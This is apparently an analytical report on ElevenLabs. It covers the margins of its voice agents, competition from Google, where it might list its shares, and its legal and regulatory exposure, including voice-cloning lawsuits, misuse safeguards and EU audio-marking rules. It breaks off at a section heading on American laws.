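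ElevenLabs makes the speech recognition and text-to-speech models, the software that manages turn-taking, and the platform that connects an agent to a client's systems. It rents most of the language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its Interaction Engine, previewed in November, combines turn-taking with a choice of language model at each step. A cheap model can identify what the caller wants, and an expensive one takes over if the problem is difficult, according to *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026).

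Models such as Gemini 4 Live threaten this arrangement because they take in and produce speech themselves, so a business that uses one doesn't need a separate text-to-speech model. But it has to accept the voice and the reasoning of a single supplier, whereas ElevenLabs' clients can keep the voice and change the language model behind it.

### What the rented models do to the margin

The Next Web reported in July that the company pays the three language model developers "tens of millions of dollars a year". A bill of $50 million would be about 8% of the company's ARR at the time, which was $600 million. But most of the bill presumably supports voice agents, whose ARR was below about $330 million in September. The same $50 million would be at least 15% of voice-agent ARR.

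ElevenLabs' gross margin also depends on how it charges for language models. Suppose a minute of conversation sells for 8 cents, and running the speech models and the platform costs 2 cents. The gross margin is 75%. If ElevenLabs also pays 2 cents for a language model and absorbs the cost, the margin falls to 50%. If it passes the 2 cents on to the client without a mark-up, it still earns 6 cents, but on revenue of 10 cents, so the margin is 60%. Either way, growth in agents could lower the company's overall margin even if it never cut prices.

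ElevenLabs' suppliers also compete with it. OpenAI and Google sell their own voice agents, and they could raise prices or withhold their newest models for a few months. ElevenLabs has some protection because it can move work from one developer to another. It also plans to help clients adapt open-weight language models to their own needs, and it is exploring language models of its own. Cheap open-weight models reduce what ElevenLabs can charge for speech, but they also reduce what it pays for other models.

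ElevenLabs also pays on-site engineers to adapt agents for large clients. Their work makes a client less likely to leave, but their time can't be copied for the next client as software can. If the company counts their pay as a cost of providing the service, its gross margin will be lower too.

### Google's price per minute

The price of Gemini 4 Live gives the doubters some evidence. Google charges about 2.3 cents for a minute of conversation, while ElevenLabs starts at about 8 cents and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 costs between 6.6 and 11 cents, according to VentureBeat figures cited in AI Founders' *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (2026). If ElevenLabs' price doesn't include the language model, the gap between it and Google is even wider.

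Google charged the same price in December as it had for its previous model in September, but the new model is better. On Tau Voice, which tests whether a voice model can complete realistic customer service requests, Google's score rose from 65.1% to 79.6%.

But as AI Founders points out, the low price and the high score come from different settings. Gemini 4 Live reaches 79.6% only when it reasons at length, and Google's extra charge for that brings the price to about 7 cents a minute. That is close to ElevenLabs' starting price and to the price of Phonic 1.1, which led the test with 87.1%. Gemini 4 Live is also still a preview. It ends audio sessions after 15 minutes, and Google does not yet guarantee the availability that a business would want for its main phone line.

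A business should care more about the cost of a solved problem than the cost of a minute. Suppose that calls last three minutes and an agent hands every call it can't resolve to a person, at a cost of $5. An agent at 2.3 cents a minute that resolves 65% of calls costs $1.82 per call, including the cost of human staff. One at 8 cents a minute that resolves 80% costs $1.24, which makes it a much better buy. But if both resolve 80%, the agent with the lower price per minute is the better buy, at $1.07 per call.

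So ElevenLabs can charge more for its agents as long as they solve noticeably more problems than rivals' agents do. Google's improvement between September and December shows how quickly a rival can narrow that kind of gap. Companies such as Sierra and Decagon, which also sell customer service agents, are trying to narrow it too.

### What ElevenAgents' growth shows

ElevenAgents' ARR grew at least as fast as the number of conversations it handled between February and September 2026, so revenue per conversation held steady or rose. This is rough evidence that competition was not forcing ElevenLabs to cut prices sharply, because sharp cuts should have made conversations grow much faster than revenue. The price per minute could still have fallen sharply if conversations became a good deal longer.

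With ARR below $330 million and more than 15 million conversations a week, ElevenAgents brought in less than about 42 cents per conversation in September. At 8 cents a minute, 42 cents would pay for a little over five minutes, a plausible length for a customer service call.

ElevenLabs is the source of all these numbers and of most of what is known about its clients' results. In its September post, ElevenLabs (2026) said an analysis of its own customers found that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster on average than chat agents. People may take different problems to a phone line than to a chat window, so the comparison may be a poor measure of the agents themselves. The figure also measures speed, which is easier to improve than the share of problems that stay solved.

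The post names many organisations that have adopted the agents since February, including the insurer Admiral, Customers Bank and the restaurant software company SevenRooms. It also says that five of the world's ten largest technology companies and five of the ten largest insurers use ElevenLabs' technology in daily operations. Daily use could mean thousands of calls a day or one team making training videos. Murphy writes that Yahoo, the property company Westgate and the Dutch telecoms company KPN are getting better outcomes from agents that understand context, but gives no measurements. The claim needs them all the more because KPN is also a shareholder.

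Staniszewski reported a more interesting result in July, also without a figure. Revolut and Klarna use the agents to remind people about payments, and he said that callers are often more honest about their situation with an AI than with a person. If so, the agents would be worth paying for even where a human costs no more. The clients can best confirm this, and an independent account of how much more money they recover with the agents would be stronger evidence than another well-known client.

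Some of the company's newer features should make clients slower to leave. The number of companies using its agents across several channels, such as phone, email and WhatsApp, has doubled since February. A feature called Memory will let an agent recall what a returning customer said before. A client that leaves after two years would have to rebuild its connections and might lose those records, whereas replacing a text-to-speech model is comparatively easy.

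### The chief executive's own forecast

In October 2025 Staniszewski reportedly said that voice models will become commodities, products so alike that buyers choose mainly by price. He thereby accepted the doubters' main point. ElevenLabs can't expect to spend many more years charging several times its rivals' prices for speech alone, and by his own account its models will not be enough to support the valuation.

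He has long argued that the product around the model matters as well, so he isn't conceding that the company will lose its pricing power. He told Sequoia Capital in an interview that this product layer "keeps helping us to win" against the large developers. He also explained that audio models are smaller than language models and need less computing power, so a small company with good ideas and carefully labelled recordings can compete with a rich one. That was encouraging for ElevenLabs when it was the small company, but it now applies equally to Speechify, Cartesia and Fish Audio.

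Staniszewski still considers the models important. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that the company's main defence is in the voice layer itself, and mentioned more than 1,000 contractors who label its audio data. He acknowledged that other companies try to train their models on ElevenLabs' output, which would let them benefit from that work without paying for it. The two positions are compatible if he expects better models to win clients now and the agent platform to keep them later. But the platform would have to grow quickly, because about half of ARR or more still came from other products in September, and many of their customers can easily switch to a cheaper offer.

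### Figures that would settle it

Revenue retention would be the most useful figure. It would compare what ElevenLabs' clients from a year ago paid then with what they pay now, counting those who left as zero. A result well above 100% for large organisations would mean that they spend more even though cheaper voices are available. The company should report customers who sign up online separately, because growth in large contracts could hide heavy losses among them.

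The second is the average price per minute, for agents and for text-to-speech, in each quarter since 2024. List prices are a poor substitute because large clients rarely pay them. A slow decline in the average price would be normal and even healthy if the cost of running the models fell just as quickly. A drop of 30% or more in a single year, with costs unchanged, would suggest that ElevenLabs was matching its competitors' prices to keep its clients.

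Gross margin would show whether ElevenLabs' costs had fallen as fast as its prices, provided that the company reported agents separately from its other products and stated where it counts the costs of language models and on-site engineers. If the margin on agents stayed above 70% while their price fell, voices could become cheap without much harm to ElevenLabs. If it was nearer 50% and falling, the company would be growing mainly by reselling other developers' models and its own engineers' time, and a $33 billion valuation would be very hard to defend.

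## Where the shares would trade: Warsaw, New York or London

ElevenLabs' choice of exchange will affect who can easily buy its shares and how many it can sell at once. In March Staniszewski presented Warsaw as one of two exchanges in a possible dual listing and did not specify the other. dev.ua's *ElevenLabs is preparing for an IPO in the next 2-3 years*, which relays a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people who mentioned New York or London. The article also describes the Warsaw listing as planned, whereas Staniszewski's own word was "considering".

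He said he included Warsaw because the founders wanted to "give back something", and dev.ua describes the aim as supporting a new wave of innovation in their home region. He does not appear to have returned to the subject since. Dina's account of his September remarks and the one from November both cover the timing of an IPO, but neither names an exchange.

### The case for Warsaw

Warsaw's market has had two very good years. Its broad index, the WIG, rose in 2025 and gained another 34.2% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Parkiet's *Hossa na GPW i rekordy w ETF-ach. Wrześniowy raport warszawskiej giełdy* (2026). The WIG and the WIG20, which tracks the largest companies, both closed at record highs on 16 November (Money.pl's *Nowe rekordy na giełdzie w Warszawie. Indeksy na niewidzianych wcześniej poziomach* (2026)).

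Average daily trading on the main market also rose, from 1.9 billion zloty in 2025 to 2.5 billion zloty (about $650 million) in the first eight months of 2026, according to GPW, the company that runs the exchange (GPW (2026)).

ElevenLabs would easily attract attention in Warsaw. Its founders are now among the richest people in Poland, and the largest companies on the exchange are mostly banks and energy groups. Small investors have also become more active. Jastrzębski told the March conference that the number of active retail clients at brokerages rose by 45% in 2025 and that the value of shares they bought in offerings more than quadrupled. The increase in purchases is less impressive than it looks because there had been few offerings to buy into.

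The shortage of new companies has continued. Warsaw had ten debuts in the first nine months of 2026, but about half were transfers from NewConnect, the exchange's junior market. The tenth, a brokerage, sold no new shares when it moved in July, according to Parkiet's *Dywidenda, konsolidacja, rozwój. Dom maklerski po debiucie na GPW snuje ambitne plany* (2026). Some of the best-known Polish companies have listed elsewhere, including InPost, which runs parcel lockers and listed in Amsterdam in 2021.

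Warsaw's rising index is only modest evidence that the exchange would suit ElevenLabs. Jastrzębski attributed the 2025 gains largely to the biggest companies and to foreign investment in them. A fund manager who made money on Polish bank shares will not necessarily pay more than 30 times revenue for an AI company.

### The case for New York

New York has far more money to invest in technology. Trading in American shares exceeds $500 billion a day, more than 700 times Warsaw's total. The base offering in Anthropic's IPO equalled about two-thirds of the value of all order-book trading in Warsaw in 2025.

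Specialist investors also matter to a company that is hard to value. An analyst in New York can compare ElevenLabs with dozens of listed software companies, and large technology funds employ people who do little but make such comparisons. Wellington and T. Rowe Price already own shares in ElevenLabs. Zatoński (2026) notes in *ElevenLabs wycenione na 22 mld USD* that the company stresses its Polish roots but its investors come mainly from the United States.

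A New York listing could eventually lead to a place in the S&P 500, which would require funds that track the index to buy the shares. ElevenLabs would first have to be consistently profitable under American accounting rules.

New York's size has a drawback. A $22 billion company would be among the largest in Warsaw but one of several hundred that size in the United States, where it would compete for attention with Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI.

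### The case for London

ElevenLabs' head office and largest office is in London. In September 2025 the company had 68 employees in Britain and 61 in the United States, according to *NVIDIA invests in Polish AI startup ElevenLabs*. It has more than doubled in size since then, so the split may now be different.

British regulators have made listing easier. In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority merged its two main categories of listed company, dropped compulsory shareholder votes on most large deals and gave founders more freedom to keep extra voting rights. The government then exempted shares in newly listed companies from the 0.5% tax on share purchases for three years. The exemption would help ElevenLabs little unless it had a British parent company, because the tax applies mainly to shares in British companies.

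In 2025 Staniszewski said his interest in London depended on whether the UK would "start accelerating". He gave no test that anyone could check, and he could have meant the stock market, the economy or government policy. If he meant the stock market, the reforms count in London's favour, but companies have continued to leave. The Cambridge chip designer Arm listed only in New York in 2023. Wise, a payments company founded in London by two Estonians, listed in London in 2021, but its shareholders voted in 2025 to move its main listing to the United States.

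Wise is the closest parallel to ElevenLabs, and its decision about where to list suggests that a London head office is a weak reason to choose London. If ElevenLabs lists in Warsaw and one other city, that city is more likely to be New York than London.

### Where the company is registered

Eleven Labs Inc., the group's probable parent, is registered in Delaware, the American state whose company law venture capital firms know best. The place of registration matters more than the location of the head office, because Delaware law would govern the directors' duties and shareholders' rights wherever the shares traded. Most rules on what the company must tell investors would come from the market where it listed.

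With an American parent, ElevenLabs would come under the SEC's ordinary domestic rules in New York, however many of its staff are in Europe.

Listing only in Warsaw would be awkward for ElevenLabs because it is a Delaware company. When an American company sells shares abroad without registering them with the SEC, American law puts limits on reselling them to Americans for a time. ElevenLabs' biggest shareholders are American, and they will want to sell to other Americans.

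A dual listing in New York and Warsaw would need two approvals. The SEC would review the American filing, and an EU regulator would review the European prospectus. For a company from outside the EU, that is generally the regulator of the EU country where it first offers or lists its shares, which in Poland is the KNF. Once the KNF approved the prospectus, ElevenLabs could use it across the EU, but not in Britain, where the FCA decides. The EU accepts accounts prepared under American standards, so the company would not need a second set.

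The two documents have to agree, so a question from one regulator can force changes to both, and the listing date depends on the slower review. Jastrzębski said in March that the KNF wanted to settle timetables and approval dates with companies in advance and to shorten its reviews. Doing so would make the two listings considerably easier to coordinate.

ElevenLabs could also create a new parent company in Europe. Klarna put a British company at the top of its group before its IPO. But if the same shareholders owned the new parent, American tax law would probably still treat it as American, so the company would go through the move and still be subject to American tax.

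### How the same share trades in two places

Each market keeps its own electronic records of who owns shares. The central depository is KDPW in Poland and the Depository Trust Company (DTC) in the United States. If Polish investors owned five million ElevenLabs shares through KDPW, KDPW would hold five million at the DTC, either directly or through a bank.

Suppose one of those investors wanted to sell 10,000 shares in New York. Her broker would ask KDPW to remove them from her Polish account, and KDPW would release 10,000 shares at the DTC to an American broker, leaving the total number of shares unchanged. The transfer typically takes a day or two and carries a fee. American trades now settle in one business day and Polish ones in two, but the EU plans to move to one day in October 2027, before ElevenLabs would list on its current timetable.

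Because shares can move between exchanges, their prices on each exchange stay close together. If a share cost $100 in New York and a dollar bought 3.86 zloty, it should cost 386 zloty in Warsaw. At 390 zloty, a trader could buy in New York, sell in Warsaw and make about 1% before costs. Such trades would push the Warsaw price down until the profit disappeared.

They can do so most easily when both exchanges are open, which is only for about an hour and a half each afternoon in Warsaw. For the rest of the Polish trading day, dealers would have to guess the opening price in New York, and would protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

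This gap is the main reason trading gathers in one place. Suppose it were 5 cents in New York and 40 cents in Warsaw. An investor who bought 10,000 shares and later sold them would lose $500 to the gap in New York and $4,000 in Warsaw. Large funds would therefore trade in New York, which would narrow the gap there further and leave fewer buyers and sellers in Warsaw. Polish savers might still prefer their home exchange, because they could pay in zloty and avoid currency charges, but they trade in much smaller amounts.

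Warsaw has seen this happen. Banco Santander, the Spanish bank, listed its shares there in 2014, and nearly all the trading stayed in Madrid.

### How much Warsaw could absorb

At $22 billion, ElevenLabs is worth almost 85 billion zloty. Zatoński found that only two Polish companies on the exchange were larger at the end of September: the energy group Orlen, at 170 billion zloty, and the bank PKO BP, at 155 billion. In February, when ElevenLabs was worth $11 billion, 11 companies on the exchange were larger, by XYZ's count. At $33 billion, or about 127 billion zloty, ElevenLabs would still rank third at September's share prices.

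The size of the IPO would depend on how much of the company ElevenLabs and its shareholders chose to sell. The largest IPO in Warsaw's history, by the online marketplace Allegro in October 2020, raised 9.2 billion zloty before the banks used their option to sell extra shares. The table assumes an exchange rate of 3.86 zloty to the dollar.

| Share of ElevenLabs sold | At a $22 billion valuation | At a $33 billion valuation | Compared with Allegro's IPO |
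|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.1 billion (4.2 billion zloty) | $1.7 billion (6.4 billion zloty) | 0.5 to 0.7 times |
| 10% | $2.2 billion (8.5 billion zloty) | $3.3 billion (12.7 billion zloty) | 0.9 to 1.4 times |
| 15% | $3.3 billion (12.7 billion zloty) | $5.0 billion (19.1 billion zloty) | 1.4 to 2.1 times |

A sale of 10% to 15% of ElevenLabs at a $22 billion valuation would equal three and a half to five days of trading on the whole Warsaw market. Allegro's 2020 offering was larger by this measure, equal to nearly eight days of trading at that year's average of about 1.2 billion zloty a day. Investors still wanted more shares than were available, and the price rose by more than 60% on the first day.

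Trading on the Warsaw exchange has kept growing since. Order-book trading reached 57.6 billion zloty in July, then the second-highest monthly total on record, according to Structured Retail Products' *GPW reports record July trading activity* (2026). September's total was higher, at 59.4 billion.

Turnover is an imperfect measure because most of it is investors selling one share to buy another, while an IPO needs new money. Polish investment funds held 491 billion zloty at the end of 2025, up more than 60 billion during the year, according to Jastrzębski. An offering of 8.5 to 12.7 billion zloty would take up 14% to 21% of a similar year's growth. Many of those funds buy bonds, and the ones that buy shares would be reluctant to put so much into one company. Warsaw could probably manage an offering of this size, but only if foreign investors bought a large part of it, as they did with Allegro.

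The greater difficulty would come after the IPO, when early investors wanted to sell the rest of their shares. A venture capital fund with 5% of ElevenLabs would own shares worth 4.2 billion zloty at the latest valuation. If the company accounted for 5% of all trading in Warsaw, about 125 million zloty of its shares would trade each day. A fund that limited its sales to a fifth of that, to avoid pushing down the price, would need about 170 trading days, or eight months, to sell its stake. If $250 million of the shares traded each day in New York, the same fund would need 22 trading days.

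These problems largely disappear if Warsaw is the smaller of two markets. If Polish investors bought a fifth of a $2.2 billion offering, they would pay 1.7 billion zloty, less than an average day's trading in Warsaw. ElevenLabs would still rank third by total company value, but the shares held in Poland would be worth about as much as those of a much smaller business.

### Allegro, UiPath and Klarna

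Three companies with roots in Europe illustrate the choice, although none of them listed on two exchanges.

| Company and country of origin | Where the parent was registered | Exchange and date | Amount raised | Valuation at the offer price | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro, Poland | Luxembourg | Warsaw, October 2020 | 9.2 billion zloty ($2.4 billion) | 44 billion zloty | 21% |
| UiPath, Romania | Delaware | New York, April 2021 | $1.3 billion | About $29 billion | 5% |
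| Klarna, Sweden | England | New York, September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $15 billion | 9% |

Allegro's IPO, the biggest in Warsaw, showed that a company can raise billions there. Luxembourg's regulator, rather than the KNF, approved the prospectus because Allegro was registered in Luxembourg. But Allegro earned nearly all its money in Poland, where millions of people used its website. ElevenLabs sells worldwide, so Polish fund managers would have less of an advantage in judging it.

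UiPath, which makes software that automates office work, is more like ElevenLabs. It started in Bucharest, took American venture capital, moved its head office to New York and did not list in Romania. Klarna chose not to list in Stockholm, even though it was one of Sweden's best-known companies. In both cases, the appeal of American investors outweighed the founders' attachment to their home country.

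The two New York listings also suggest that 10% to 15% may be too high an estimate for the size of the offering. If ElevenLabs sold between 5% and 9% at a $22 billion valuation, it would raise $1.1 billion to $2 billion, less than Allegro raised in dollars. Selling fewer shares makes an IPO easier to complete but leaves fewer to trade afterwards, which is a particular problem if trading is split between two exchanges.

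Shares have lost value after listing in both Warsaw and New York. Allegro was worth 30.6 billion zloty in February 2026, according to XYZ, about 30% less than at its Warsaw IPO, although the city's WIG index had more than doubled over the same period. UiPath went public in New York at $56 a share, below the $62 that private investors had paid two months earlier, and its shares traded at less than half the offer price from mid-2022 to the end of 2025. Klarna's shares fell below their offer price within three months of its New York listing. Listing in New York would give ElevenLabs more buyers, but they might not pay as much as private investors have.

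### How Poland has responded

The Warsaw exchange (GPW) does not appear to have commented publicly on the proposal. Its *IPO Handbook*, a general guide for companies, describes the exchange as the leader in central and eastern Europe. That description is fair, but it would not sway a company that can list in New York.

In June, Vinci, a fund belonging to Poland's state development bank BGK, invested just over 40 million zloty in ElevenLabs and became its first Polish institutional investor, according to Rzeczpospolita's *BGK inwestuje w ElevenLabs. Ma powstać centrum sztucznej inteligencji AI Lab Poland* (2026). The stake was only about 0.1% of the company, and the finance minister, Andrzej Domański, said that money was not the point. The announcement included a plan for AI Lab Poland, a centre for researchers and entrepreneurs. *Poland takes an $11M stake in ElevenLabs* (Dina, 2026) described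 the plan as an attempt to produce more Polish AI companies.

The investment gives the government a friendly relationship with the founders but almost no votes, and it has no publicly known condition requiring a Warsaw listing. If the founders mainly want to give something back, they can already do so through AI Lab Poland, with much less trouble than a second listing.

At the March conference Jastrzębski argued that the number of listings depends on more than regulation, and he called on brokers to bring more companies to market. ElevenLabs does not need Warsaw's brokers to find investors, so the brokers would have to offer something New York's banks can't, such as access to hundreds of thousands of Polish savers.

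### Would it be among the first European AI companies to list?

According to dev.ua, Staniszewski wants ElevenLabs to be one of the first AI companies based in Europe to start preparing for an IPO. Others have wrongly repeated this as a claim that it would be one of the first to list. UiPath was already selling AI software when it listed in April 2021. Darktrace, a Cambridge company that uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks, listed in London the same month. Exscientia, an Oxford company that used AI to design drugs, listed in New York that October.

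The claim is more plausible for companies that build generative AI models, which produce speech, text or images, but even there ElevenLabs would have competition. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2025 that the company planned an IPO, and the German translation company DeepL was reportedly considering an American listing later that year. Either might list before ElevenLabs, whose target is still about two years away.

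ElevenLabs has a better chance of being the first large generative AI company to list in Warsaw, where it has no obvious rival.

### Signs that Warsaw is more than a gesture

A token Warsaw listing would be easy to arrange. ElevenLabs could raise all its money in New York and list the same shares in Warsaw some months later. This would be somewhat more convenient for Polish investors, but the Warsaw exchange would see little trading and Polish funds would have had no part in the IPO.

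The clearest evidence of something more serious would be a fixed portion of the IPO for investors in Poland, including small ones. A fifth of a $2.2 billion offering would be worth 1.7 billion zloty, enough to give local funds a reason to study the company. ElevenLabs would need an approved EU prospectus to sell those shares to the public, so applying to the KNF at about the time of its SEC filing would be an important step.

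Some signs could appear earlier. If the company planned to sell shares in both places in late 2028, it would want a Polish bank or brokerage and lawyers who know EU rules among its advisers by that spring. It could also ask the exchange whether a foreign company listed elsewhere could join the WIG20, since membership would create steady demand from Polish funds. Staniszewski could clarify his intention at any time by saying that Warsaw investors will be able to buy shares in the IPO itself.

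If Warsaw still handled a tenth of the trading in ElevenLabs shares a year after the listing, it would have kept a far larger share than it did with Banco Santander.

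## Legal claims and rules a prospectus would have to disclose

Wherever ElevenLabs lists, its prospectus will have to describe the lawsuits and regulations that could seriously hurt the business. In the United States, a company must describe each material case, including the court, the alleged facts and what the plaintiffs want. It can usually leave out a claim for damages of less than 10% of its current assets, which are mostly cash and money that customers owe. EU rules require a company to disclose any case from at least the past 12 months that may significantly affect its finances.

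Under American accounting standards, a company records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts. People who buy shares under an American prospectus can sue over a material error or omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Companies therefore list even remote risks, and investors can learn more from the amounts set aside than from the number of risks listed.

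ElevenLabs has more to disclose than most software companies because its models are trained on recordings of people and can imitate their voices. The speakers may object to the training, and criminals can misuse the imitations.

### The audiobook narrators' case

On 29 August 2024, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in Delaware's federal court, along with two authors and a publisher. They said ElevenLabs had cloned the narrators' voices to make "Bella" and "Adam", two stock voices that customers could use for free (Pappas, 2024, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*).

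The court's docket listed Vacker v. Eleven Labs as a copyright suit, according to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024). The copyright claims relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the digital locks on works such as audiobooks. The narrators also relied on state law, including the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity.

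The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. It was the first settlement in any of 48 copyright suits against AI companies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025). That November they filed a *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own costs, and the settlement terms are confidential. No court decided whether ElevenLabs had used the audiobooks or whether doing so was illegal, so other narrators can still sue.

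A ruling in a case against Lovo, a smaller rival, suggests that state law is a greater threat to voice companies for now than federal copyright or trademark law. In July 2025 a New York federal judge let two voice actors pursue Lovo for breach of contract and violation of their publicity rights, but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Copyright protects a recording but not the qualities of the voice in it. The judge let the actors rewrite their claim about training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).

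### The Illinois biometric case

The most serious pending claim is under state law. On 11 May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and narrators sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Chicago (Amer v. Eleven Labs), seeking to represent everyone in a similar position. Their lawyers filed parallel suits that week against eight other technology companies, including Nvidia, which owns shares in ElevenLabs.

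The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a "voiceprint". Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) gives only the plaintiffs' side. They believe that ElevenLabs trained its models on their publicly available recordings, and say it never asked them.

Much of the case depends on what a model keeps from its training data. A text-to-speech model that speaks in many voices typically uses a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how one person sounds. When a customer clones a voice, the software computes an embedding from a short clip and uses it to steer the model. The plaintiffs argue that training does the same for every speaker and that the results are voiceprints, even if they end up spread across the model's parameters. ElevenLabs could reply that training blends many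 speakers and that nobody can pick out one of them afterwards.

Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, reported that experts think the cases could depend on whether the voiceprints are identifiable. A California federal court refused to end a BIPA case against Meta before trial. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn’t Mean to Create*, the ruling shows companies that voice data capable of identifying people creates a legal risk even if nobody uses it to identify them.

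The plaintiffs' main weakness is that they can't yet show ElevenLabs used their recordings. They infer this from the kind of audio such models need and from ElevenLabs' silence about its sources. In 2024 the same Chicago court dismissed a suit by a man who believed an app maker had trained its AI on his photographs. The judge found that he lacked standing and that the court had no jurisdiction over the app maker, according to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against “Magic Avatar” AI App Disappear* (2024). ElevenLabs, a Delaware company based outside Illinois, can make both arguments. If it won on jurisdiction alone, the plaintiffs could sue again in another state.

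Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss their cases in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported that in August the nine suits were before seven judges, and that Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all. No court appears to have ruled since on whether the case against ElevenLabs can proceed.

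### What the Illinois case could cost

BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs say ElevenLabs broke five parts of the law and owes each person damages for each part. A court might accept only one of the five claims. The table shows how much the total depends on the number of claims accepted and the size of the class.

| People in the class | One negligent violation each | Five negligent violations each | Five intentional violations each |
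|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million | $1.25 billion |

The plaintiffs believe that ElevenLabs' models learned from hundreds of thousands of speakers, but the class would include only people with a claim under Illinois law. Illinois has a little under 4% of the American population. If there were 300,000 speakers and all were American, about 11,000 would be from Illinois, so the upper end is probably closer to the middle row than to the bottom row.

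Past settlements vary widely. Facebook paid $650 million in 2020 over facial recognition. Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 each, in what Meisel describes as the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints. At that rate, a class of 10,000 would receive about $9 million.

The plaintiffs also want a court to make ElevenLabs destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed voices. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed similar terms in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built on users' pictures. Courts seldom order this in private lawsuits, but the demand would make the case hard to leave out of a prospectus even if the damages looked small.

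The Facebook case took about five years from the first complaint to a settlement, so Amer v. Eleven Labs could still be open in late 2028. A company about to list has good reason to settle, and this could give the plaintiffs leverage because their lawyers can see Staniszewski's timetable.

### Patents and music

Cedar Lane Technologies, a Canadian company, also sued ElevenLabs in New York in September 2025 over a patent on interactive audio publications, according to Ex Parte's *Cedar Lane Tech Inc v. Eleven Labs Inc*. Cedar Lane has brought many such suits against technology companies, and they often end quickly. No outcome seems to be public, and the claim is unlikely to matter to investors unless it threatens a main product.

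No record company appears to have sued ElevenLabs over music. It launched its music generator with licences in August 2025, while its rivals Suno and Udio launched without them and the major labels sued both, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue* (2026). ElevenLabs has deals with the rights group Merlin, the publisher Kobalt and the music company Believe, and calls the model "fully licensed". The Illinois plaintiffs point out that ElevenLabs has not said this about its speech models.

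### Misuse, and how well the safeguards work

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in it. A magician hired by a political consultant had made the recording with ElevenLabs' software. He said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. ElevenLabs' ability to trace audio to an account helped it suspend the account within days, but did not prevent the calls. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

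ElevenLabs tightened access to voice cloning in early 2023, soon after its public launch, when users made celebrities appear to say offensive things. It now has four main safeguards that work at different stages, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

For its most accurate clones, ElevenLabs checks consent by asking the speaker to read a text aloud and comparing the reading with the uploaded recordings. Its instant clones, which need only a short clip, have had a weaker check. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six cloning services. Its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of them, including ElevenLabs, which only asked them to tick a box confirming that they had the right to do it. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder, for example by asking for a recorded statement of consent.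 ElevenLabs asked users for more identification than four of the other services, which required no more than a name or an email address.

ElevenLabs also blocks the cloning of some voices, mainly those of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six services in 2024 and found that only ElevenLabs stopped researchers from cloning the voices of American and British politicians, though it still let them clone those of EU politicians. The block only covers people on a list, and a private person whose relatives might receive a fake call for help is unlikely to be on it.

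The other two safeguards are tracing and a public tool that estimates whether a clip came from ElevenLabs. When reporters tried the tool on the Biden call, it gave a probability of 84%. The tool can help an investigator, but a voter who picks up the phone has no chance to use it. Most people can't rely on their ears either. In a 2025 study of ElevenLabs clones, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

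All of these tests predate Eleven v4, and the company may have improved its checks since. No newer independent test of its consent checks seems to be available. American fraud figures do not reliably show how many scams use cloned voices, let alone whose software made them. An investor would learn more from how many accounts ElevenLabs suspends each year and how many of those it finds before a victim complains.

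### Europe's duty to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI audio generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also design voice agents so that callers know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The rules cover anyone who sells such systems in the EU, including companies with head offices in London.

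The marking duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Dina reported. That extension may not cover Eleven v4, which ElevenLabs launched on 28 September. If v4 counts as a new system rather than an update to an old one, the duty applied to it from launch.

Companies commonly mark audio either by attaching signed metadata, a digital label stating where the file came from, or by hiding a watermark in the sound. Metadata is easy to check but is lost when someone re-records the clip or plays it over a phone line. A watermark can survive this, though phone networks discard much of the sound and determined users can try to remove the watermark. Metadata alone would do little for phone calls, which are ElevenLabs' fastest-growing business.

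ElevenLabs has joined C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for signed metadata, and its detection tool could be part of how it meets the new duty. But the company doesn't appear to have explained publicly how it meets that duty, or whether audio from its live agents carries a watermark. The deadline passed only days ago, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence about whether it complies.

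The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. If recognised revenue for 2026 is $530 million to $560 million, as estimated, 3% would be about $16 million, close to the fixed amount. If revenue reached $1.15 billion in 2027, the maximum would rise to about $35 million. ElevenLabs would probably lose more money if a large customer had doubts about using a product that broke the law.

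### American laws on voices

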